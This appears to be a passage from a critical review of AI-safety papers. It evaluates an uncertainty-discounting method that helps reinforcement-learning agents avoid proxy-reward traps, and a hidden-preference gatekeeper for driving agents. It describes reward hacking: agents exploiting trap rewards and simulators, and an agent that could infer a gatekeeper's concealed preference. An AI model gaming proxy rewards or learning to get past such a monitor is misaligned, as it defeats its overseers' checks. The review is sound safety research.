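An action with an estimated value of 6 and a disagreement of 1 from each source scores 2, so it ranks below an action with an estimated value of 3 and no disagreement.

The formula works as intended only for positive values. An action worth −2 with the same disagreement scores −0.67, so the agent prefers it to one that is certainly worth −1. Singha proves that more disagreement lowers the score when the estimated value is positive. But utilities have no natural zero, so subtracting a constant from every value could reverse the effect. The exponential criterion doesn't have this problem, because adding a constant to every utility adds the same constant to the criterion.

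Singha tested the method in small grids where the agent gained 10 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for each step, and certain tiles were traps. Visiting a trap added 4 to the observed reward but lowered the true reward. In the last 100 episodes on a 10 × 10 grid with three traps, the agent that used discounting visited traps 274 times, 93.6% fewer than the standard deep Q-learning agent's average of 4,289.5. Three methods that limit changes to the agent's behaviour or penalise unfamiliar actions did no better than the standard agent.

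A comparison on a smaller grid separated the parts of the method.

| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16.2 |
| Measures disagreement between estimators, no discount | 14.8 |
| Measures both kinds of disagreement, no discount | 13.5 |
| Discounts for annotators' disagreement only | 9 |
| Discounts for estimators' disagreement only | 4 |
| Discounts for both | 0 |

This is useful evidence that measuring uncertainty does little good unless it affects what the agent chooses. It is much weaker evidence that disagreement can reveal errors in a proxy, because the annotators were programs that Singha designed around the traps. One estimated a penalty close to the true one, one rated the traps as mildly attractive, and one gave them wildly varying rewards, so the agent had a signal of uncertainty exactly where the proxy was wrong.

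An agent can also avoid traps without doing the task. On the 10 × 10 grid, the discounting agent's average reward was 1.23. An agent that reached the goal in every episode would average an observed reward of at least 2, even if it took all 80 permitted steps, so if 1.23 is the observed reward, the discounting agent often failed to reach the goal. On the smaller grid, its true return was −4.0, compared with −19.8 for ordinary Q-learning. But an agent would also get −4.0 by wandering for all 40 steps without reaching the goal or a trap.

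Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. It reports an observed return of 9.1 for the same agent on the smaller grid, though the observed and true returns should be nearly equal if the agent avoided the trap. It gives the gap between the two returns as 3.2, but the reported values differ by 13.1. For the 10 × 10 grid, another table reports 10 trap visits instead of 274, and 141 for the baseline. The reduction is similar in both tables, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

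Singha also tested the method on two simulated walking robots. On one, ordinary agents reached returns of about 350, while the discounting agent stayed near 110. Singha interprets the higher returns as exploitation of the simulator, because a separately trained robot that had to move smoothly averaged 108. This is plausible, but a return near 110 doesn't by itself show that a robot walks well.

The method's theory assumes that the average size of the proxy's error is at most some increasing function of the two kinds of disagreement. Any error that everybody shares violates this assumption. If all the annotators prefer longer answers, and all the estimators learn from them, they will agree about an answer that is far too long. Singha acknowledges that estimators can agree on a misleading reward and suggests that human disagreement may reveal the problem, but it can't if the people make the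 same mistake. Singha also lists as limitations that the feedback was simulated and that training takes two to three times the resources needed for a single estimator, and says that tests with real people are still necessary.

### A gatekeeper for driving agents

*Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (Walters, Kaufmann et al., 2025) proposes leaving the agent's objective unchanged and adding a gatekeeper, a separate program that evaluates the agent's plans. The gatekeeper has a prior preference that the agent doesn't see. It simulates the future under the agent's current plan and adds up the free energy of each step, giving later steps less weight. If the total is too high, it intervenes.

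Walters and colleagues suggest using expected free energy for uses such as research, where exploring is worthwhile, and using the free energy of the future for safety-critical uses, because it discourages exploring. The people affected supply the preference, P̃, by saying how many times as desirable the best outcome is as the worst. If they say 100 times and losses range from 0 to 1, P̃ is proportional to exp(−4.6 × loss).

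Walters and colleagues tested this in a simulation of 24 cars on a motorway, running each arrangement 1,200 times. Twelve cars were background traffic, and the other twelve drove aggressively unless a gatekeeper switched them to a defensive style. Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures, ten steps ahead, and averaged its result with those of its neighbours. The loss combined speed, collisions and distance from other cars.

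With gatekeepers in all twelve cars, the average loss fell below that of both all-aggressive and all-defensive driving around step 25. Collisions were about as rare as with defensive driving for the first half of the run, but more common after that. With gatekeepers in only four cars, there were slightly fewer collisions than with none.

Despite the measure's name, this experiment didn't involve risk sensitivity. The simulated cars could observe everything relevant, and Walters and colleagues assumed that the loss and the preference were accurate, so they dropped the information terms. This left only the expected loss, discounted over time. A guaranteed loss of 1 and a 1% chance of a loss of 100 would therefore count as equally risky. The experiment shows that looking ahead can improve driving when the goal is right, but it doesn't test what happens when the goal is wrong.

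Walters and colleagues suggest that hiding the preference could help prevent reward hacking, since an agent can't directly maximise a score it doesn't know. The protection would weaken if the agent could infer the preference from which plans the gatekeeper allowed. In the simulation, the two driving styles were fixed and the gatekeeper only chose between them, which left little opportunity to exploit an error in the loss. A learning agent with thousands of plans to try would be a harder test of the protection.
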